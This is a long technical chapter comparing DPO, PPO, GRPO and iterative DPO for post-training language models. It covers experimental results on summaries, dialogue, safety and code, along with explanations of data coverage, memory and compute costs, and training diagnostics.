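The second term widens the gap, and the third limits how far it widens. If both responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the average $\rho^2$ would be proportional to that of the KL divergence, so the third term would act as a real KL penalty. When the responses come from the reference model, this is approximately true only while the policy is close to its starting point. Further away, minimising the third term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and shift that probability to responses outside the data.

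Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to old responses that the current policy would still write and less to those it wouldn't. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

The cap on the weight is meant to keep a few very large values from dominating training. In the table for one pair, the policy with the wrong order has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the cap. The policy that has learned the right order by making the chosen response more likely has a weight of 0.14. If both responses have become less likely, the weight is about 0.000000015, and the pair has almost no further effect.

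The method therefore works much like early stopping applied to each pair separately. Once both responses in a pair have become rare, it prevents the pair from causing further displacement, but for the same reason the pair can do little to make the chosen response likely again. Reweighting also provides no information about responses the reference model never produced.

Nguyen and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through the summary data, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At $\beta = 0.01$, the win rate with importance sampling kept improving or stayed level, and the KL divergence settled at about 30. The other methods, except χPO, peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. On conversations, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with importance sampling to the chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared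 with 71.1% for DPO. The method's developers ran these tests on one small model, and the gain on conversations is modest compared with the difference in stability on summaries.

Sampling new pairs from the current policy would address the mismatch directly, but each pair would need a label, usually from a reward model, so training would lose much of DPO's simplicity. Fresh pairs are also not enough if the two responses don't differ in a way that matters. The refusals that made Llama less safe were responses the model had written itself just before training.

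## Experiments comparing PPO and DPO

The paper that introduced DPO found it slightly better than PPO. Most later comparisons have favoured PPO or a similar method, with a large gap on programming problems and a small one on general assistant tasks. Few of these experiments isolate the effect of the algorithm. The two methods use different training responses and different losses, and experimenters have often tuned one more carefully than the other.

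### The original result on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues started both methods from the same version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had already been trained on human-written summaries. Both methods used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each policy's summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which add randomness, PPO's summaries could become no better than the original GPT-J's, while the quality of DPO's declined much less.

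DPO's lead over PPO depends on the judge and the judge's instructions. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points for the sample of 272. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% of the time when they didn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions about concision for their main results because those win rates were closer to people's.

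On news articles, a kind of text neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's beat them 26% of the time.

A smaller experiment suggests that PPO could have worked better. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. A successful PPO run with the true reward and a KL penalty should come close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If it falls well short, the optimisation is probably at fault, and better settings might fix it.

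The same paper's dialogue test compares DPO with PPO only indirectly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

### Stronger PPO on dialogue and safety

In 2024 Xu and colleagues tested how much careful tuning could improve PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B with both methods on a public set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the other 28% ties. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those that people had chosen in the dataset. PPO won 57% of those comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%.

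Xu and colleagues also trained models to put safety before helpfulness, using a dataset with safety labels. PPO's policy gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO's only 55.4%. Much of this gap arose because the starting model had been trained on a general set of instructions, so the answers in the safety dataset were unlike its own. When they first fine-tuned it on the dataset's safe answers, DPO's figure rose to 71.8%. It reached 95.8% when they also removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. But removing the pairs with two safe answers made the policy much less helpful, since those pairs showed which safe answer people found more useful.

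### Programming problems

The largest differences came from programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and those that passed the public tests competed for 10 submissions to the hidden tests. For APPS, the score is the share of problems that the model solved with five programs. These are the results for the 34-billion-parameter model:

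| Method | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0% | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset. After one pass through the data, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems. This could be an extreme case of probability moving to responses outside the data, but they did not trace the cause. They also tried iterative DPO, using tests to label the model's own programs as correct or incorrect, but the resulting model still did worse than the supervised model.

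PPO did not use a reward model on these code problems. On APPS, its reward was 10 if a program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, so it had no reward-model errors to exploit. The code results therefore don't show how PPO would compare with DPO when both rely on human judgements.

Iterative DPO got its labels from the same tests, but it needs a correct and an incorrect program for each problem. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model. If that model solves a problem 1% of the time, all five will fail in about 95% of cases. When all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so on the hardest problems iterative DPO was still learning from programs the model had not written.

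PPO's advantage over supervised training also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with PPO and 30.0% with supervised training alone. PPO was ahead by 2.7 points at 13 billion parameters and by 5.8 points at 34 billion.

### Three changes that rescued PPO

Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO did much worse than the supervised model on APPS. They then added three changes, one after another:

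| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Normalised advantages added | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% |
| Larger batches added | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% |
| Moving reference model added | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% |

Normalising the advantages means rescaling them within each batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the reward or on how many programs in the batch passed.

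Larger batches help most when success is rare, because with too few successes each update depends heavily on chance. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has no passing program about half the time, while a batch of 512 almost always has at least one.

The third change slowly moves the reference model's parameters towards the policy's, using a moving average. It works like a gradual reference reset.

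On APPS, whether PPO beat iterative DPO depended on PPO's settings. Basic PPO solved 18.0% of introductory problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO and 44.4% for tuned PPO. Judged by the basic version alone, PPO would have appeared to damage the model. Tuning mattered much less on dialogue, where basic PPO scored 0.706 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO.

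### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues made a closer comparison with Tülu 2 13B, which is built on Llama 2. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy directly with DPO. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to train a second policy with PPO, on prompts from that dataset. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

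| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | DPO truthfulness | PPO truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

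Some of these category averages depend on a single dataset. PPO's lead on safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on safety. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's deficit on truthfulness. PPO was ahead on truthfulness with UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall.

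The choice of data had a much larger effect than the choice of algorithm. Replacing Chatbot Arena with UltraFeedback raised the average by 6.3 points with either method. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO. The best results came from synthetic data in which a model rated each response on separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the ratings were then combined.

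PPO's small lead may reflect changes in style as well as ability. Its policies were much more likely than DPO's to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems when the prompt contained no examples, which could explain the gain on reasoning. They also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general instructions.

Ivison and colleagues then increased the size of PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, training it on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, the larger reward model raised the gain over the supervised model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. With PPO, accuracy on school mathematics problems improved from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. A reward model that is much better at picking out good responses therefore doesn't guarantee a much better policy.

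### Mathematics at several model sizes

A more recent comparison covers more algorithms but a narrower task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, describes about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 models, all in one software framework. The models trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems. DPO and its relatives used pairs of responses that the models had generated themselves. The online method was a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. These are the GSM8K scores for some of the methods:

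| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO was 8.9 points ahead of DPO. At 0.5 billion it was slightly behind, possibly because the smaller model wrote too few correct solutions to learn from. Li reports no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the lead grows or disappears in larger models. The ranking of the offline methods changed a great deal with model size. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, went from last at 1.5 billion to first at 7 billion.

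The lead didn't carry over to other tests. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on harder mathematics problems that they had not trained on, GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were all within half a point of one another.

Some of the differences come from formatting. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7% under strict answer-format rules and 62.9% under more flexible ones. Formatting had a small effect at 1.5 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead there, but it contributed to SimPO's first place at 7 billion.

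Li also compared DPO with 19 of its variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse. The best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but even that difference did not pass the strict threshold Li used to account for the many comparisons, so the experiment could have missed real gains of a few points. Li also ran every variant with its published default settings, and some might have done better with tuning.

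The study measures how well a model solves problems with known answers. It uses no human preferences or learned reward model, so it can't show which method makes a more helpful assistant or resists reward hacking better.

### A task on which DPO did better

On-policy training doesn't always give the best results. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether a model follows the text in its prompt when that text contradicts what it has memorised. For example, the model might be given a passage that puts a famous building in the wrong city, then be asked where the building is. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with five versions of GRPO, three kinds of supervised training and DPO.

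The main test used 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. Among answers that gave either the prompt's version or the memorised one, the starting model followed the prompt 55.8% of the time. DPO raised this to 64.6%, while the best GRPO version reached 59.5%. Over four repeated runs, DPO gained 9.2 points on average, and the two repeated GRPO versions gained 0.6 and 1.7. On questions from the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, the DPO policy followed the prompt 96.4% of the time, up from 58.6%.

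Ordinary GRPO did improve on what it was rewarded for, answering questions from a passage. Its score rose from 44.2 to 56.3, while DPO left that score unchanged. Four of the five GRPO versions were not directly rewarded for relying on the prompt over memory, whereas DPO's preference pairs came from a dataset built for that purpose. Gupta and Gupta describe their experiment as a comparison of complete training recipes, in which the data, the objective and the amount of training can all differ.

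The fifth version of GRPO is a fairer comparison, because it trained on contradictory passages and was rewarded for giving the passage's answer. It gained only 0.8 points in a single run, possibly because the model rarely gave such answers, so GRPO had little to reinforce. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a general advantage of training on outside responses is that they can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce reliably.

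But this explanation is incomplete. Gupta and Gupta used supervised training to make the passage's answer more common in the model's samples, then applied a GRPO recipe again, but GRPO added only 0.1 points. They don't conclude that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for the task, and they cite other work in which GRPO improved grounding with a reward designed for that purpose.

### Why fresh responses might help

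PPO's advantage is puzzling when it uses a learned reward, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and so gives PPO no extra information about what people prefer. Tang, Guo and colleagues ran experiments to find out what sampling adds in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024).

One experiment trained online and offline policies with the same loss, IPO, and changed only where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled the pairs in four public datasets, in place of people. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model first learned from the same pairs, then labelled fresh pairs from the current policy for it to train on. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the gold model judged the results.

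Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpfulness. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence. This was even though Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method, and only one fixed set for the online method. PPO's critic and clipping can't explain the gap, because neither method used them.

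Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that online training might benefit from the greater variety of responses, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a policy offline on them. This made little difference on three of the datasets, but on Chatbot Arena it brought the offline policy close to the online one. Without shuffling, training on the saved pairs repeats the online run exactly, so the order must matter. Each pair is most useful when the policy is still similar to the version that generated it.

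Another experiment tested whether poor responses in the original datasets were also holding offline training back. The final online policy generated new pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these much better responses produced a policy only slightly better than the supervised model and far worse than the online policy that generated them. A policy can lower the offline training loss without becoming more likely to generate either response in a pair.

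Better classification did not explain the gap either. The online policies produced better responses, but their implicit rewards ranked less than half of the original pairs correctly, compared with between 60% and 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy was almost unrelated to response quality.

The gap also remained with larger policies and with a loss closer to that of supervised training. Offline training improved most reliably when it used pairs written by a model close to the starting policy, as in the first stage of an online run.

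These experiments used small models from an older family, and all of the main runs used IPO instead of DPO. They are good evidence that the source of the responses matters, but a poor guide to how large the gap would be in a current system.

### Coverage and the ease of judging

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains the gap by coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent those that a policy might produce. One way to measure it is the largest ratio

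$$\max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the stored responses came from. If a policy gives a response 50% of the time and $\mu$ gives it once in a thousand, the ratio is at least 500, and the data contain very little evidence about that response.

Offline training needs data with good coverage of every policy it might reach, because its loss can't restrain responses outside the data, as in the three-response counterexample from Xu and colleagues. In on-policy training, the KL penalty applies to a response outside the data once the policy samples it, so the data need to cover only policies fairly close to the reference model.

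Tang and colleagues' shuffling test rules out variety alone as the cause, since the shuffled data contained every response from the online run. It does not rule out this more specific form of the coverage argument, because those responses cover the path that the online policy took. An offline policy that trains on them in a different order may drift somewhere else, where the data do not constrain it. The safety results fit this argument well, because DPO improved when Xu and colleagues first trained the starting model on responses from the dataset.

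A second explanation, from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), is that judging a response can be easier than writing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve it. Similarly, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to train a reward model to recognise a good answer, but not enough to train a policy to produce one. Sampling lets the policy write new responses and learn from the reward model's scores. This requires no new information about people's preferences, as long as the reward model generalises better than DPO's implicit reward.

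This predicts that a separate preference model should judge new responses more accurately than a policy does. Tang and colleagues found that, on pairs from the online run, their preference model was indeed more accurate than either the online or the offline policy used as a classifier, though its accuracy fell as the policy drifted. The comparison was not quite even, because the preference model could read both responses together, while the policy had to score each one separately.

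A good judge helps only if the policy writes responses worth reinforcing and the training algorithm can use them. Gupta and Gupta trained a policy with GRPO, rewarding it for giving the passage's answer, which was trivial to check, but the policy barely improved. The larger reward model that Ivison and colleagues tried also had little effect outside mathematics.

### Fresh data or a different loss?

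PPO differs from DPO in both its data and its loss. Training with DPO's loss on newly generated responses helps separate the effects of the two. In *iterative* DPO, the latest policy generates a set of responses, a reward model or other judge labels them, and the policy trains on those pairs before the next round. In *online* DPO, which Guo and colleagues explored in 2024, every update uses new pairs. *Semi-online* DPO updates the model that generates the responses only after a set number of training updates. Zhao and colleagues describe online preference training as bringing the feedback closer to what the model itself generates.

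In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a few rounds of iterative DPO brought its results closer to PPO's. In the safety experiment, iterative DPO produced 86.7% safe answers after one round and 99.7% after two, the latter about the same as PPO. On dialogue, it closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO in the separate reward model's scores. PPO still won more of the GPT-4 comparisons with iterative DPO, 36% to 28%, and the rest were ties.

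We can't tell from these gains which explanation is right. Fresh responses improve coverage, but the policy also benefited from the separate, learned reward model that labelled them. Labelling the old responses with the same reward model would help to separate the two effects.

Iterative DPO did not close the whole gap with PPO. After four rounds of safety training, its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. On programming problems, it did worse than the supervised model despite nearly perfect labels. This could mean that PPO's loss is better suited to hard problems, because PPO can learn from one successful program without pairing it with a failure. But the difference in training data could also explain the result, since iterative DPO used solutions from the dataset when its own samples failed and refreshed its data much less often than PPO.

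*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives a more direct comparison, on mathematics problems with verifiable answers and on general instructions. Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and all three did much better than offline DPO. If this holds more widely, most of DPO's disadvantage comes from training on stale responses, and developers could remove much of that disadvantage without changing the loss.

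Responses can be slightly out of date for this to work. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved pairs slightly, so that each one arrived a little early or late, performance hardly changed, but it fell sharply with heavier shuffling. PPO also works with some delay, since its later gradient steps on each batch use responses from a slightly older policy. The safe delay probably depends on how quickly the policy changes, so a refresh interval that works at one learning rate may be too long at a higher one.

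## Cost, data and engineering effort

On-policy training usually takes far more computing time than DPO, mainly because the policy must generate new text throughout the run. PPO also needs more memory because it trains a second network, the critic. DPO avoids most of this computation and memory use, but it needs preference comparisons that suit the current model, and its failures are hard to see unless developers generate text to check for them.

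### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

A network in training typically needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The optimiser, which calculates the updates, takes another 12, for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. A frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for the parameter. At 70 billion parameters, that makes 1.12 TB for a network in training and 0.14 TB for a frozen one:

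| Method | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all networks full size | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.52 TB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 1.12 | – | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.40 TB |
| DPO | 1.12 | – | 0.14 | – | 1.26 TB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 1.12 | – | – | – | 1.12 TB |

PPO would need at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and ordinary DPO at least 16. GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty needs only the policy, so it takes no more memory than the smallest version of DPO.

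DPO's dataset never changes, so developers can run the reference model over the data once, store one log-probability for each response, and then drop the reference model. On-policy methods can't do this because the policy generates new responses during training.

The sum leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. These grow with the number and length of the responses, and DPO processes two responses for each pair. The sum also leaves out the generation cache, which lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the earlier text. For a model with the architecture of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so generating 256 responses of 16,000 tokens at once would take about 1.3 TB. Many systems also keep a separate copy of the policy for generation, at 0.14 TB per copy.

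If the critic and reward model have only 7 billion parameters each, PPO needs about 1.39 TB of memory, slightly less than GRPO with a full-size reward model. The critic can also share most of its layers with the policy. This saves nearly all of the critic's memory, but the two networks' updates can then interfere with each other.

Low-rank adapters save much more memory. These are small matrices that developers add to a frozen network and train in its place. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the network, DPO needs about 151 GB, and switching the adapters off gives the reference model without using extra memory. If PPO's policy, critic and reward model all start from the same model, developers could attach separate adapters for each to one frozen network. PPO would then need about 164 GB, only slightly more than DPO.

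QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the frozen network at lower precision. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model with QLoRA in less than 48 GB of memory. The experiments did not establish that QLoRA performs as well as full 16-bit fine-tuning at that size.

### Why generation takes so long

A model can train on all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to write them one at a time. For each new token, the GPUs must read the whole network from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed. A 70-billion-parameter policy takes up 140 GB, so GPUs that can together read 20 TB per second need at least 7 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a response of 16,000 tokens takes nearly two minutes.

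Generating many responses together is more efficient because they share each read of the network's weights. But some responses are much longer than others, and Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that in synchronous training, each update has to wait for the slowest ones. They cite measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time for a training step. The share depends on the model, the task and the system. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), it was at least half for GRPO with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

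In *TAILROLL* (2026), raising the maximum response length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens tripled the time spent on generation, from 645 to 1,946 seconds per step. The rest of the step also took longer, so generation still accounted for roughly two thirds of the total. Better scheduling of the responses cut the total at the 16,000-token limit from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds, so a good deal of the step time depends on engineering.

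Scoring the responses takes little time by comparison. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls a reward model's scoring time negligible, because the model processes each response in a single pass. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer.

Developers can also generate larger batches, but then the later updates in each batch train on older responses. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that generation took more than 95% of the time in their PPO runs. Raising the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 cut the time for a run from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. At first the change badly destabilised training, because the critic learned too slowly to give reliable advantage estimates. To stabilise it, they had to recompute the critic's predictions and the policy's probabilities just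 before each update.

### What complete runs cost

The table gives GPU-hours for DPO and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

| Models | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.07 | 6.1 | about 90 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.33 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 14 | 441 | 32 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 115 | 1,256 | 11 |
| Olmo 3, all final runs | 1,947 | 115,142 | 59 |

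The Qwen 2.5 figures come from Li, who trained both methods on the same mathematics problems. The Qwen3 figures come from Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who adapted two models to Cantonese in *CantoneseLLM v2*. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the costs of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Writing responses took 69% of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning hours, and updating the policy took the rest.

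Reinforcement learning cost more in every case, but the ratios vary too widely to give a general rule. In the last three rows, DPO and reinforcement learning were successive stages with different data and aims, so those ratios partly reflect how long the developers chose to train. None of these reinforcement learning runs needed a learned reward model, which would have added to the cost.

Including development, Olmo 3 used about 67,000 GPU-hours on DPO and 1.41 million on reinforcement learning. Development accounted for 97% of the DPO hours and 92% of the reinforcement learning hours. Reinforcement learning took 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in the final runs but only 21 times as many in total, because the developers did proportionally more experiments with DPO.

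Some training time is lost to failures. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the first release's final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. A full set of DPO runs at different learning rates needed about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

The computation used for reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's computation in petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day). The 175-billion-parameter model needed 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, so PPO added less than 2%. Three years later, the Olmo 3 developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or about 12% of the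 GPU-hours in the model's two main pretraining phases. The increase is large, although the first percentage is based on operations and the second on GPU-hours, and GPUs do fewer operations per hour when they generate text. Neither percentage includes the cost of paying people to compare responses.

### What data each method needs

DPO needs preference pairs, ideally with responses like those the current model writes. Reinforcement learning can need much less stored data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a replication of the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which used 371,767 pairs for DPO, then 29,689 and 7,499 prompts for two stages of reinforcement learning. But those prompts came with a way to check the answers. Without such a check, PPO and GRPO also need preference pairs to train the reward model.

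Once the reward model exists, PPO can train on further prompts without new labels, but this is useful only if the reward model can judge the answers. Ivison and colleagues trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from the training set of a school mathematics benchmark. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% when they used general prompts. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons did worse on prompts unlike its own training data. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general set did not improve the overall average, and with a Llama 3 policy the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

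More pairs are not always better. In Ivison and colleagues' DPO experiments, training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, and training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs gave 58.1. The source of the responses also had little effect. When they trained on 10,000 pairs written by strong, middling or weak models, the averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. All of these pairs came from other models, so the result doesn't show what fresh responses from the policy would have added.

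There is no general figure for how quickly a preference dataset goes stale. The shuffling experiments by Tang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the change in the policy matters more than the age of the data. A rough check is to compare the current model's log-probabilities for the stored responses and for its own. If it averages −0.5 per token on its own text and −1.5 on the stored text, a 200-token stored response is $e^{200}$ times less likely than a typical response of its own of that length. DPO would then be adjusting the probabilities of text that the model almost never writes. Developers could fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before running DPO, or collect new pairs.

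A reward model also goes out of date, but more gradually, because it can score text that was not in its training data. Developers can use the same reward model to try several values of $\beta$, train another policy or label new pairs for iterative DPO. Each use reduces the need for new human labels if the reward model is still accurate on the new responses. On-policy responses are usually used for only one round. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that standard training then discards them, even though generating them takes a lot of compute.

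Many products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which judge one response at a time. DPO can't use them directly, because two users rarely rate different responses to the same prompt. KTO, a relative of DPO, makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, without pairing them. In Li's tests on mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5% over five runs and DPO averaged 49.8%, a difference too small to be meaningful. At 7 billion parameters, KTO scored 80.2% and took about 460 minutes, while DPO scored 83.9% and took about 360.

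Li's labels came from problems with known answers, whereas users' ratings are much less reliable. Developers can also train a reward model to predict thumbs-up ratings and use it with PPO, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that they would need to check independently for flattery.

### Catching failures during training

On-policy runs produce samples at every step, so many failures show up in measurements the software already collects. One GRPO variant in Li's study scored 0.15% on mathematics, down from 19.6% before training. Between 73% and 85% of its probability ratios had reached the clipping limits, and its KL estimate had become an invalid number. A developer monitoring either measurement could have stopped the run early.

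DPO's training loss is a much less useful warning of problems, because it can keep falling while the chosen responses become less likely. Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately reveals this, and generating responses shows whether their quality has suffered. A large loss also doesn't always mean a poor model. In Li's study, the loss of one DPO variant grew to 84, but the model scored 52.6%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary DPO.

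These are the most useful measurements to plot:

| Measurement | Warning sign | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | A sudden jump, or a steady rise with no gain in quality | Read samples and check the learning rate and $\beta$ |
| Response length | Length and reward rise together | Compare responses of similar length |
| Held-out reward | It falls while the training reward rises | Go back to an earlier version |
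| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Both fall sharply | Generate responses to the training prompts |
| Share of tokens at the clipping limit | It becomes unusually large | Take smaller or fewer steps on each batch |

Held-out reward is the score from a reward model that isn't used to train the policy. This reward model works best if it was trained on different comparisons, since two models trained on the same data may make the same errors. For DPO, measuring KL divergence, length and held-out reward requires generating extra responses, but a few hundred from each saved version of the policy are enough to show large changes.

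General benchmarks can miss problems in the text a model writes. Cheng and colleagues found that they could not tell from multiple-choice scores whether their models reasoned in the intended language. They separately measured how often the reasoning was missing, how long it was, which language it used and whether the response ended properly. Supervised training had shortened the larger model's reasoning to about a tenth of its former length.

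### Deciding when to stop

The best stopping point depends on what developers want to improve. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes through the prompts and tested the policy along the way. Its ability to follow precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and its mathematics score peaked at the end of that pass. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, kept rising, probably because the reward model had also learned from GPT-4's preferences.

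A safer procedure is to choose the tests and the largest acceptable loss on each beforehand, save versions regularly and keep the best one that meets those limits. DPO needs several saved versions within the first pass through the data, since weakly constrained runs on summaries often peaked after a quarter of it. If a benchmark score falls, raising $\beta$ may not restore it. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text worked better for InstructGPT than raising $\beta$, which substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored two of the lost benchmark scores.

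Human comparisons are too expensive to run on every version of the model, so they are best used to choose among the last few. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent comparisons, and measuring it to within 2 takes about 2,400. People should compare the responses without knowing which version produced them. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their training comparisons labelled only once to save money, but they acknowledge that repeated labels would help identify disagreements between labellers.

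People should also read some of the responses with the highest rewards. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. If the exploit earns the highest rewards, the top 100 of 10,000 responses will almost all contain it.

### Conditions that favour each method

DPO is the best fit when a team has limited compute and preference pairs similar to its model's current outputs. Each run uses little enough compute that the team can try several settings and use some of the savings to generate and judge responses from each version. This advantage shrinks if the pairs no longer resemble the model's outputs and the team has to pay for new ones.

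Iterative DPO suits a team that has a reliable judge but doesn't want to run generation and training together. The team can generate each round of responses on whatever machines are free, without delaying an update while the longest responses finish. Each new round still requires generation time and labels.

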